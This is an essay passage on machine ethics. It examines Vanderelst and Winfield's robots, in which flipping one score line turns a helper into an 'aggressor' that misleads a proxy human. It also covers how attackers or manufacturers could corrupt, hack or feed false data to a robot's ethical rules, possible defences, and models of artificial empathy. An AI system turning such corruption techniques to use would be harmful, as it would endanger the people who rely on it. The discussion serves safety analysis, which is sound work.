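| Competitor | Walks to the correct button and blocks the proxy | Walks to the correct button; proxy reaches the wrong one |
| Aggressor | Points to the wrong button; proxy switches to it | Does nothing; proxy reaches the wrong button |

### One trial, three choices

An invented layout shows how the line produces these choices. The buttons are 2 metres apart. The two robots start a metre from the midpoint, on opposite sides of it, and walk at the same speed. The left button is correct, and the proxy has just started walking towards the right one.

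| Assistant's action | Where the proxy ends up | Proxy's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Right button (wrong) | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Walk left | Right button (wrong) | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Walk right | 35 cm from the right button, facing the assistant | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Point left | Left button (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Point right | Right button (wrong) | 0.08 | 1.00 |

The helper compares the proxy's scores and points left. The competitor compares its own scores, four of which round to 1.00. It walks left because that takes it furthest from the wrong button, but this scores only about 0.00001 higher than standing still. The formula rewards keeping away from the wrong button and gives nearly the same score to a robot that has pressed the correct button as to one that has pressed nothing.

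The aggressor reverses the sign of the proxy's scores, so −0.08 is now the best value and −1.00 the worst. Doing nothing, walking left and pointing right tie for first place. Vanderelst and Winfield say the aggressor never approached the correct button because its own gain did not motivate it. But the formula gives approaching that button and standing still the same score, so something else must have settled the tie, possibly a default of doing nothing.

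The predictions are the same in all three versions, so a robot can predict what is good for someone without caring about her.

### How much the one line proves

Vanderelst and Winfield infer that building ethical robots inevitably makes it possible to build unethical ones, because both need the same abilities. They call their result "hardly surprising", and it follows from the formula alone. The trials also show that the reversed robot works on real hardware, at least against a proxy that always goes where the robot points.

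The trials do not show that the ethical machinery made harm easier. In this game, a robot could make the proxy lose its reward every time by always pointing to the wrong button, without predicting anything. The worry is more serious for harder tasks, where Vanderelst and Winfield argue that harming someone effectively takes knowledge of her weaknesses, preferences and emotions. A helper needs much of the same knowledge. People who have learned to follow a helper's advice would probably also keep following it for a while after it turned bad.

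Other robots that predict people's movements carry some of this risk. A delivery robot might subtract points from any plan that brings it too close to a pedestrian, and if someone made it add the points instead, it would seek pedestrians out. Vanderelst and Winfield call explicitly ethical robots "uniquely vulnerable" because a small number of rules directs their behaviour, and they say turning an ordinary robot into a weapon would be much harder. They did not compare the two, and the delivery robot's penalty might take just as few rules. Winfield's milder phrase in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), "unusually vulnerable", seems more accurate. Unlike most delivery robots, an ethical robot has a measure of how well things turn out for a person, and it may have actions, such as pointing, that are meant to change what she does.

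The reversal was easy because one line of code decided what counted as a good outcome. Some developers instead train the robot to behave ethically. The review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) lists 22 papers that build ethics into the reward, the score that a system learns to maximise. Reversing the reward doesn't change a robot that has finished training, so an intruder would have to retrain the robot or replace its network. The manufacturer could still do either before selling it.

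Many newer designs still have a part that someone could edit. A robot that follows a written constitution could become dangerous if someone rewrote the text. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) gives a learning system explicit moral rules, with an optional order of priority. Changing that order could change which duty the system follows when duties conflict.

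Short, readable rules are also easier to inspect than a trained network. If someone altered Bremner and colleagues' robot to prefer the task that was worse for the person, the model checker would detect the change. It would not detect a change to the distance measurements, because it does not verify them.

An attacker could also make the robot cause harm without changing its program, by giving it false information. If the experimenters had told the helper that the wrong button was correct, it would have steered the proxy to a penalty exactly as the aggressor did.

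### Protecting the rules

In the 2018 version, Vanderelst and Winfield say that a manufacturer could corrupt a robot's ethics by adding unethical behaviour, much subtler than that in the experiments, to exploit vulnerable customers. They compare this to Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal and say that no technical measure would stop a manufacturer from doing it. They expect the fear of exposure to deter manufacturers to some extent, and standards such as BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, to encourage them to act ethically.

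A user or support engineer could also choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose, so Vanderelst and Winfield would remove adjustable ethics settings. But *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) points out that people in different cultures expect different behaviour from a robot, even in a minimal dilemma. It therefore argues that many systems whose designers fixed their ethics suit one context and not general use.

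Poulsen offers a compromise in his own contribution to the 2019 collection. He describes an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the controls but locks her out if she is about to hit something. The designers set the safety limit, and the wheelchair follows the user's preferences only within it.

Vanderelst and Winfield consider hacking the most serious risk, and imagine someone altering the ethics settings of an entire fleet of driverless cars. They suggest encrypting the rules, or making each robot authenticate them by connecting to a secure server. In the preprint of their paper, failed authentication disables the robot, but in the 2018 version it disables only the ethical rules, and the robot carries on without them.

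Shutting down is reasonable for a robot that is standing still, but could be dangerous for a car at speed. Carrying on without the rules keeps the car under control, but then an attacker can block a robot's connection to the server as an easy way to stop it from rescuing anybody.

Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that these measures would stop the most determined hackers, who might steal the keys. The preprint expresses the same doubt about determined unethical designers, who would not need to steal anything. Authentication can confirm that a robot has the rules its manufacturer approved, but the manufacturer may have approved bad ones. Authentication also would not detect false information about which button is correct.

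### Law and oversight

In both versions, Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineers cannot solve the problem alone. They hold that people are always responsible for a robot's behaviour, and they call for regulation and legislation. At the time, product liability law and weapons law already applied to some robots, but proposals for robotics in general had not led to binding codes of conduct.

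The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, describes it as sorting AI systems into tiers by risk, and a system may change tiers as its design changes. In his view, most current systems are implicit ethical agents, meaning that their designers built in safety limits. A law aimed at robots with explicit ethical rules would therefore cover very few systems so far.

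Czyszczoń proposes an index of a system's complexity, autonomy and predictability to help lawmakers decide who is responsible for the system. The helper and the aggressor would get the same rating, because reversing the sign that determines which outcomes a robot prefers changes none of these properties. People could use such an index to decide how closely to supervise a robot, but the supervisor would still have to check which outcomes it prefers.

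*Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (Aijaz, 2026) sets out grounds on which outsiders could challenge a machine's moral decisions. Aijaz thinks the most important is that people must be able to give feedback, intervene and override the machine, but concedes that challenges usually come after a product is in use and that high-stakes settings do not always leave time for them. If a robot were steering a person towards a hole, she would have only seconds to react. An override would help her if she could reach it in time, but it would also give an attacker another way to control the robot.

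### Whether to build moral machines

Some critics would avoid these risks by not giving robots ethical rules. The best-known paper making this case, *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018), argues that engineers have always dealt with dangerous machines by adding safety features or limiting where people use them. A lift has a sensor that keeps its doors from closing on anyone, and nobody thinks it needs moral reasoning. Even in life-and-death settings, designers can leave the decision to a person. Corti, for example, analyses emergency calls to estimate the risk of a heart attack, but the human operator decides what to do.

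Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think developers who want safe robots should call them "safe", since the word "moral" invites people to believe that a robot cares about them. They propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, while academics continue to study them.

Winfield replies that if a passer-by stops a girl who is looking at her phone from walking into a hole, most people would call the act good as well as safe. When a robot does the same, he attributes the good intention to its designers, not to the robot. But he agrees with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that explicitly ethical robots are not inevitable, and he is sceptical about using them outside the laboratory. He calls their proposed moratorium premature only because commercial development had not begun. *Should Moral Machines be Banned?* (2020) goes further, rejecting the argument for a moratorium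 and making a provisional case for selling such machines.

Winfield still advocated ethical robots in the 2016 preprint, but the 2018 version ends with "serious doubts" about letting real safety-critical robots, such as driverless cars, make ethical decisions. Both versions report the same experiments, so the argument about hacking and other misuse must account for much of the change. His 2025 title, *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, suggests that he is still sceptical.

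Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, offer the fullest defence of building them. They agree that a toaster needs only to be safe, but argue that safety is not enough in some other cases. A robot that is only safe will not push anyone into a river, but it also will not try to save someone who falls in. A robot also needs more than safety to decide which of two people to protect, or whether to respect a patient's refusal to take medicine. They would build moral machines for such cases when leaving the decision to a person is impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

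The two sides also disagree about a car that will not start if the driver has been drinking. Suppose a woman who has had a few drinks needs the car to escape a violent partner. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins think this shows how hard it is to say what a "good" machine should do. Formosa and Ryan reply that a simpler car would do no better, because it could not take her danger into account.

The argument about inaction is the strongest of these for a rescue robot, because there is no equivalent of a lift sensor to catch a stranger walking towards a hole. A fence or cover would work, though, wherever someone already knows about the hole. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, argues that people should make certain decisions because machines lack conscious experience, which matters for relationships and responsibility. That argument seems more relevant to choosing a patient's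 treatment than to preventing a fall that will happen in five seconds with nobody else nearby.

Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, discuss the risk that someone might corrupt a moral machine's rules, which is not among the nine objections to moral machines that Formosa and Ryan answer. They point out that machines without ethical reasoning can be corrupted too, so leaving it out will not solve the problem, and adding it might even make some systems more resistant. But if the technique that lets a machine reason about ethics is easy to turn to unethical ends, they consider this "a severe counter-weight" to the reasons for building it. They also warn that a corrupted machine that is good at explaining itself could persuade people to accept what it does.

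Cave and colleagues would reserve ethical reasoning for situations where nobody can write a specific enough rule beforehand. In their example, a factory must shut down its machines whenever a person walks in. Detecting the person may be difficult, but the ethical part is trivial. A robot guarding one hole is similar, because nearly all the difficulty is in predicting the fall. Its designers could give it one fixed rule instead of general machinery for weighing people's interests, which would leave an attacker less to exploit.

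Designers could also limit the damage from a corrupted rule by making the robot light and slow, with a separate circuit that cuts the power on contact. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend these ordinary safety features, which would work regardless of the ethical layer's output but would not stop the robot from pointing someone towards the hole.

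## Judging whether the robot has empathy

A robot that steps into a woman's path to keep her from falling into a hole may not care about her, though she may well conclude that it does. One reason for doubt is that the aggressor in the shell game made the same predictions as the helper and used them to make the other robot lose. Whether the helper has empathy depends on what the word means, and philosophers and psychologists use it for several different things.

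### Knowing, sharing and caring

Cognitive empathy is knowing what another person thinks or feels. Affective empathy is sharing the feeling while recognising that it is the other person's. Empathic concern, which many authors call sympathy, is caring about the other person's trouble and wanting to relieve it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* entry distinguishes empathy and sympathy from two similar reactions, emotional contagion and personal distress. In emotional contagion, people catch a mood without noticing where it came from, as in a panicking crowd. In personal distress, another person's trouble makes someone feel bad on her own account. A guest at the funeral of a friend's child may have all four reactions at once. She catches the sadness in the room, imagines how the parents feel, feels sorry for them, and is upset at having to be there on a busy day.

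The reactions can also occur separately. Someone who knows what depression is can infer that a patient feels sad without feeling sad himself. A person can be so overwhelmed by sharing someone's suffering that she has no concern left for the sufferer. Some philosophers think a detached recognition that somebody is in need can be enough to prompt concern, without any shared feeling.

Definitions of empathy differ in how much they require. *Empathy Skills and Habits* requires both taking the other's perspective and sharing the feeling. Zaki et al. (2016), in *Empathy*, define it as the ability and tendency to share and understand other people's internal states. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) requires much less of AI, counting any agent that has beliefs about another's mental state as capable of empathy. A robot could meet the last definition and fail the first,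 so it is more useful to look for each component separately.

### What the robot knows about the person

Winfield allows that his robots can have a machine version of simple beliefs, such as the belief that another agent is heading for danger and so must be unaware of it. On the loosest definition, a robot with this belief has some cognitive empathy.

This is weak evidence of empathy, though, because the robot assumes such ignorance by default. It will be right about a woman absorbed in her phone, but only by chance, because it never checked what she was looking at.

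The robot lacks part of the process that the philosopher Alvin Goldman describes in his version of simulation theory. According to the encyclopedia article *Simulation Theory*, an onlooker gives her own decision-making system pretend beliefs and desires and takes it "off-line", so that it produces a prediction instead of an action.

Dennett objected that simulating another person is really a form of theorising. Someone who imagines being a suspension bridge in a high wind can rely only on what she knows about the physics of bridges, and imagining being another person might be no different. Goldman replied that people can simulate something either by using a theory of how it works, as with the bridge, or by running a similar process of their own.

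The rescue robot treats the person like the bridge. In its simulation, she is a body that moves according to a rule, and the robot never simulates her making a decision. This fits Winfield's description of the robot as a hybrid. The robot that worked out another's subgoals by planning the same route itself came closer to Goldman's account, although it compared only the lengths of the two routes.

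### Whether it shares a feeling

Winfield says that his robots neither have affective states nor model them. Vanderelst and Winfield write about predicting the person's "internal states", but these are only the distance-based safety value and the obedience value in the robot's score. The robot calculates obedience from its own action and never observes how the person reacts, so the value doesn't measure her satisfaction or annoyance.

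They suggest that a robot with a sufficiently complex model of people could also simulate emotions, and that it should use those simulations to judge its actions. Their own robot did not do this. If it had, it would have gained cognitive empathy but not affective empathy, because predicting fear is different from feeling it.

In the example of the hole, sharing the pedestrian's feelings would not help much. She doesn't know that she is in danger, so she isn't afraid. A robot that shared her mood would also feel calm and would have no reason to move.

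The psychologist Martin Hoffman uses a wider definition that covers this case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counts a feeling as empathic if it suits the other person's situation better than one's own. A woman who feels sad while watching a child play happily, because she knows the child is seriously ill, would qualify. So would an onlooker who feels alarm for the pedestrian. But the onlooker must first know that there is a hole and that the pedestrian is unaware of it, so in this case the useful part of affective empathy depends on cognitive empathy.

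### Concern as a number

The robot's concern for the person lies entirely in the part of its score that counts her safety. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, treat concern in the same way, as a single weight called λ (lambda). Written so that higher is better, their formula is:

*value of an action = (1 − λ) × own expected payoff + λ × partner's expected payoff*

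They tested it on simulated agents playing repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

In a single round, if an agent expects its partner to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 at any weight λ and defecting is worth 5 × (1 − λ), so the agent cooperates only if λ is above 0.4. Against a partner that always defects, cooperating is worth 5λ and defecting is worth 1, so the agent cooperates if λ is above 0.2. An agent with a weight of 0.5 would therefore keep cooperating with a partner that always defects, getting nothing while its partner got 5 points a round.

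The simulations, in which the agents also learned and could plan ahead, showed both effects. Agents that gave their partner's payoff zero weight mostly defected, and learning to predict the partner did not make them noticeably more cooperative. When both agents had a high enough weight, they kept cooperating, but if one weight was much larger than the other, the more concerned agent could be exploited. A negative weight represents spite, much like the reversed sign that produced the aggressor.

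This is good evidence that predicting someone and giving weight to her welfare are separate parts of a machine. It does not show whether the weight amounts to concern, because Albarracin and colleagues set the weight by hand and, for their purposes, define empathy as that weight.

People's concern for others also affects much more than their choice between a few known actions. A passer-by who cared about the pedestrian would probably check afterwards that she was all right, and might come back to put a barrier round the hole. The e-puck turned back to its goal as soon as H was out of danger. Giving H's safety more weight would not have changed that, because the score did not cover anything that happened later.

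### An agent that imagines changing places

The rescue robot treats holes as bad for people only because a programmer specified that they are. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) wanted an agent to work out such harms from its own experience. They argue that if a robot learns that a fall damages it, it could reasonably expect a fall to damage most other things with bodies.

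They started with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns from trial and error how much future reward to expect from each action in each situation. Their agent has two such networks. The first learns only what is good for the agent. The second, which chooses the actions, also takes account of somebody else. After each step, the program builds an imaginary scene in which the agent and its neighbour have changed places, and the first network estimates how good that scene would be for the agent. The second network then learns from a mixture of the two values:

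*own value = reward now + γ × (value of the next scene)*

*empathic value = β × own value + (1 − β) × γ × (value of the next scene with places swapped)*

Here γ (gamma) makes later rewards count for less, and β (beta) is the agent's selfishness. At β = 1 the agent ignores everyone else, and at β = 0 it considers only the other.

Suppose a robot can drive through a cat or go round it. Driving through is worth 10 to the robot, and being in the cat's place afterwards would be worth 2. Going round is worth 9 from either position. With a selfishness of 1, the robot drives through, because 10 beats 9. With a selfishness of 0.5, driving through is worth 6, so the robot goes round. Its choice changes at a selfishness of 0.875, where both options are worth 9.

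Bussmann and colleagues tested the method in two gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of squares. In one, a robot shared a room with a cat that moved at random. When they collided, the one above or to the right harmed the other. The robot earned a point for each step it survived, with no direct reward or penalty for harming the cat. Harming the cat helped the robot, because the cat was the only danger in the room and left once injured.

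More selfish robots survived more easily but harmed the cat more often. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually stayed safe without harming the cat. An ordinary agent with a 100-point penalty for hurting the cat also did less harm, so the method isn't necessary when designers know what to forbid. The method's advantage is that the robot had already learned that collisions were bad for robots, so nobody had to specify the harm to the cat.

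In the other gridworld, a robot and a simulated human collected nine batteries. Each collector's first battery was worth 1 point, the second 0.9, and so on, so a robot that already had five would gain 0.5 from another, while a human with none would gain 1. The robot left more batteries for the human as its selfishness fell. The split was most equal at a selfishness of 0.5, and at 0.25 the robot ended up with fewer than the human.

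These tests are small, with results averaged over five runs. The programmers did the hardest part of the imagining by writing the code that swapped the two positions, which worked even when the robot couldn't see the cat. The robot's estimates are also limited by its experience, so one that has never fallen, even in simulation, has no sound basis for judging how bad a fall would be for somebody else.

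The method also fails when the other's needs differ from the agent's own. For example, a robot that gets a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket concludes that a cat next to a socket is well off, because it imagines itself in the cat's place. Bussmann and colleagues call their approach a version of the golden rule, to treat others as you would want them to treat you. For such cases, they suggest the "platinum rule", to treat others as *they* would want, which requires learning what others value.

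### Learning what matters to someone else

*EMOTE* (2023) describes an agent that learns to translate another agent's situation into terms of its own values. In one simulated task, two agents each collect their own kind of pellet. When the learning agent considers the other's position, it treats the other's pellets as its own and its own pellets as bare floor. It has inferred that the other agent values those pellets roughly as it values its own, or at least moves as if it does.

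Inferring what someone wants from how they move can lead to mistakes. In another task, a button stood in front of a door that the other agent was heading for, and the learning agent sometimes treated the button as something the other agent wanted. The same mistake would be much worse at the hole. A woman who walks steadily towards a hole without seeing it moves very much like a woman who wants to reach it, so a robot that inferred her wishes from her path might leave her alone, or even help her get there. To tell what she wants, the robot would first need to know whether she is aware of the hole.

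Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, based the rescue in their gridworld on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. Their agent earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.01 for each step. It could smash any vats next to it, but got no direct reward for freeing a person or for leaving the vats intact.

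The agent could fall into a vat itself, in which case it stayed trapped until the episode ended. It learned from this to estimate how its position affected its chances of achieving many randomly generated goals. It then made the same estimate from the trapped person's position, which gave it a reason to help. This partly avoids the problem of the cat at the socket, since being stuck in a vat is bad for almost any goal a person might have. A child hiding in an empty vat during a game would be an exception.

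Tong and colleagues trained versions with and without this empathy term, and with and without a penalty for side effects such as broken vats. The table gives the share of people each version freed in three layouts.

| Layout | Goal only | Goal and side-effect penalty | Goal and empathy term | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's vat blocks the shortest route | 98.7% | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
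| Person's vat is off to one side | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Rescue needs a detour | 3.5% | 0% | 100% | 99.7% |

An agent with no interest in the person freed her 98.7% of the time because her vat was in its way. When the vat was moved to one side, the agent stopped freeing her. With the side-effect penalty alone, the agent was careful with property but left the person in the vat.

Tong and colleagues also compared their agent with the 2019 method, which freed people close to its route but did poorly when freeing them required a detour. They say their agent takes a longer path in the detour layout to avoid breaking an extra vat. Their figures do not show that the penalty caused this, because the agent left 51.9% of the vats intact with the penalty and 56.1% without it. The penalty had a clear effect only in layouts where nobody needed help. In the simplest of these, it raised the share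 of vats left intact from under 1% to over 99%.

### Giving the robot something to lose

All these agents calculate another's welfare without anything resembling a feeling. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) think this is dangerous. They argue that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising emotions and performing the right responses, and that machines built this way will tend to behave like sociopaths. They think preventing this requires AI that is itself vulnerable and has the affective part of empathy as well as the cognitive part.

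In 2019, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and Kingson Man outlined a design for a machine with a sense of vulnerability. Crable explains in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that the machine would treat some of its internal variables as its "health" and try to keep them in balance. Damasio says such a machine must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". Crable adds that this kind of AI may still be some way off.

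Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested a simple version in simulation. Each agent had an energy level that it had to keep within limits, as an animal does. One agent could reach food, while its partner could not and depended on the first to pass some over. The researchers compared an agent that knew only its own energy level with three others:

- One could observe its partner's energy level, which they call cognitive empathy.
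- One could not observe the level, but a low level in the partner counted as a problem of its own, which they call affective empathy.
- One had both.

Only the agents with the affective link learned to help; the agent that could only observe did not. An agent with only the link passed food too often and somewhat indiscriminately. An agent that had the link and could also observe helped more when its partner was short of energy.

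In another test, the agents had to infer the partner's energy level from an outward "expression". Each had learned to read expressions by watching how its own changed with its energy. In a corridor where the first agent had to carry the food across, the pair lasted about 350 steps when that agent could only read its partner's state, about 2,150 with only the affective link, and between 2,600 and 2,800 with both.

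The result is less of an argument for feeling than it appears. The affective link is one line of arithmetic:

*total need = own need + 0.5 × partner's need*

This is the same kind of weighting as in Albarracin and colleagues' formula, and it is close to the rescue robot's score. Changing 0.5 to −0.5 would turn the helper into an aggressor here too. An agent whose reward ignores its partner has no reason to give food away, and Yoshida and Man showed by analysis that in their simplest task such an agent always does best by eating. The agent that only observed therefore failed because of its reward.

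The experiment also can't show whether vulnerability is necessary, because every agent in it was vulnerable. A fair test would be to give the same link to an agent with no needs of its own and see whether it helped less. The results do show that vulnerability is not enough, since the agents without the link were just as vulnerable and let their partners starve. *Against empathy-by-default* similarly argues that having feelings about one's own situation does not automatically lead to caring about others in similar situations. A brain can easily treat "I am happy" and "someone else is happy" as different things and attach different feelings to them.

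A designer would therefore have to supply the link as well as the vulnerability. Crable's description has the same difficulty. Good actions are supposed to steady the machine's balance and bad ones to upset it, but somebody has to decide which actions have which effect, and most of the ethics would be in that decision.

### Whether help without feeling is enough

On one view, empathy is defined by its function. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as, roughly, a robust and reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features and respond to them appropriately. This definition does not mention feeling, so a robot that noticed when people were in trouble and helped them in the right way would satisfy it.

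The opposing view is that a machine without feelings cannot understand harm and has no motive to prevent it. Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, examines the comparison between AIs and psychopaths and finds that both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion. She writes that understanding what it means to harm someone requires "experiential knowledge of pain", which AI lacks because, as far as anyone can prove, it is not sentient. She leaves open whether moral agents must have moral emotions.

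The argument from understanding is stronger for some decisions than for others. An engineer who has never broken a leg understands enough about falls to fence off a hole. It is harder to judge whether an elderly man would rather risk a stumble than have a robot grab his arm in front of his friends, and having been embarrassed helps. Still, people regularly learn about experiences they have not had from those who have. A robot could use the same reports, though probably with less success.

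The argument from motive relies heavily on research into psychopathy. Some studies found that psychopaths do not distinguish moral wrongs, such as hurting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the results as inconsistent and cites a later study in which psychopaths could make the distinction when the test forced them to choose. Another interpretation is that psychopaths may know that something is wrong but not care.

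If that is right, the missing ingredient is motive, not knowledge. But that doesn't mean a robot needs feelings to have a motive. Nerantzi describes the feared type as rational, unemotional and self-interested. A psychopath who lacks concern for others still has his own interests to pursue, whereas the rescue robot has only its score. The version with ordered comparisons would walk into danger to keep a person a centimetre further from the hole, which a self-interested agent usually wouldn't do.

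Nerantzi also describes Elliot, a patient of Damasio's who lost much of his emotional life after a brain tumour and surgery. He could still reason but could hardly choose a date for a doctor's appointment. Damasio thought Elliot's cold-blooded reasoning kept him from giving different values to different options. This is good evidence that people use feelings to make choices. A robot uses a formula to assign values to its options, so it does not have Elliot's problem, at least for the outcomes the formula covers.

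The best argument that empathy requires feelings is that they may be needed for general concern. Someone who cares about a child will respond to a hole, a hot pan or a bully without needing a separate rule for each, while a robot whose objective covers only distance from one hole will not. If only feelings could produce such concern, the functional view would have to require them too. Nobody has shown this, and Tong and colleagues' agent took a small step towards general concern by valuing freedom from many kinds of trap at once. But Jonas Kaplan, who co-wrote the vulnerability proposal, told Crable that a system flexible enough to do unanticipated good can also do unanticipated harm.

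Both views imply that the 2014 robot lacks empathy. It has no feelings, which one view requires, and preventing one kind of accident at one marked spot falls far short of the robust and reliable capacity that the other requires. The views would disagree about a much more capable robot that still had no feelings. When someone is seconds from falling, reliable help seems to be all that matters. Someone who wants company in her grief may reasonably want more, because she is partly asking for somebody to be sad with her.

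### Whether shared feeling would make a better rescuer

The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks shared feeling is a poor guide to moral decisions even in people. He and the philosopher Jesse Prinz point out that people empathise more readily with those who are attractive, close by or similar to themselves. Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight because it picks out one identifiable person and leaves out many others. A parent's distress at one child's bad reaction to a vaccine can outweigh the much larger number of children the vaccine saves. Bloom prefers reasoned concern for others.

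Robots could acquire similar biases. Bussmann and colleagues' program simulates changing places only with the closest other agent, so it would ignore someone farther away who was in greater danger. Yoshida and Man's agents infer others' needs by assuming that everyone expresses need as they do, which would work best for those most like them. A robot that learned to recognize pain from its own motors would have trouble recognizing it in people, much as people have trouble recognizing it in fish.

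Bloom's criticism applies only to feeling what others feel. Taking another person's perspective and being concerned for them do seem to go with more cooperation and giving, though concern can also bias people. In work by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues, people who had sympathised with one patient tended to give that patient higher priority for treatment, against their own principles of fairness. In the eighteenth century, Hume and Adam Smith had already proposed correcting our sympathies by considering how things look from a general or impartial point of view.

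This correction is easier to make in a robot in one respect, because its designers can give everybody's safety the same weight. But equal weighting doesn't guarantee fairness, since the NAO rescuer used the same safety formula for everyone and still favoured slow walkers. So although Bloom's argument is a reason not to expect shared feeling to fix a robot's priorities, it doesn't justify trusting a robot just because it has no feelings.

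### Tests that would separate the levels

Stopping a proxy human at a hole can't reveal which parts of empathy a robot has. Better tests would change one thing about the situation and leave the person's path the same:

| Change | Ability tested | Likely behaviour of a robot without it |
|---|---|---|
| The person has already seen the hole | Knowing what she believes | Blocks her anyway |
| The hazard affects people but not robots, or the reverse | Knowing what is bad for her | Ignores a gas leak, or keeps her out of a harmless puddle |
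| The person is well off the robot's route | Giving weight to her safety | Carries on to its goal |
| The robot can stop detecting her distress by turning away | Concern for her, not relief for itself | Turns away |

The original robot would fail the first test unless it asked the person whether she knew about the hole. Kolb and colleagues' robot, which tracks what a person has had in view, should do better. For a fair comparison, two people could walk towards the hole looking at their phones, with only one having inspected it beforehand. Neither should reply to a warning, because the robot could then pass by reacting to a phrase. The right response to the person who had inspected the hole might be to watch her closely and step in only if she failed to slow down.

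The test with different hazards needs to include both a hazard that endangers only people, such as the gas leak, and one that endangers only the robot, such as the puddle. A robot that always intervened would protect people from the gas leak, but would also hold them back from the puddle. Bussmann and colleagues' agent would probably get both cases wrong, since it can draw only on its own experience. The rescue robot would pass if a programmer had entered the right list of hazards, so the testers should choose hazards that its designers did not know about.

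The last test adapts one of Batson's experiments. People watched someone receive electric shocks and could offer to take that person's place. Some of them could easily leave instead. If they had wanted only to end their own discomfort, they should have left, but those who felt strong concern still tended to help. Critics reply that the helpers may have been avoiding the bad memories that leaving would bring.

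A robot with Yoshida and Man's expression reader could face the same choice. It estimates its partner's need from what it observes and treats the estimate as a need of its own. If it could lower the estimate by pointing its camera at the wall, it might learn from its reward to do so, which would be personal distress without concern. The older rescue robot might do better, because when it simulates turning away, the simulated person still walks into the hole and the outcome still scores badly. It could therefore pass a test for concern without sharing anything the person feels.

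No behavioral test can detect a shared feeling directly, because a robot that calculates the right response will behave like one that shares the feeling. Researchers could check whether the robot uses the same parts to respond to its own needs and to people's needs. For example, they could disable its response to its own low battery and see whether it also stopped responding to a person's exhaustion. Goldman, in *Mirroring, Mindreading, and Simulation*, cautions that mirroring another's state does not in itself amount to understanding it. Shared parts would not prove that the robot felt anything, but they would show that its response to the person was more than a separate term in a score.
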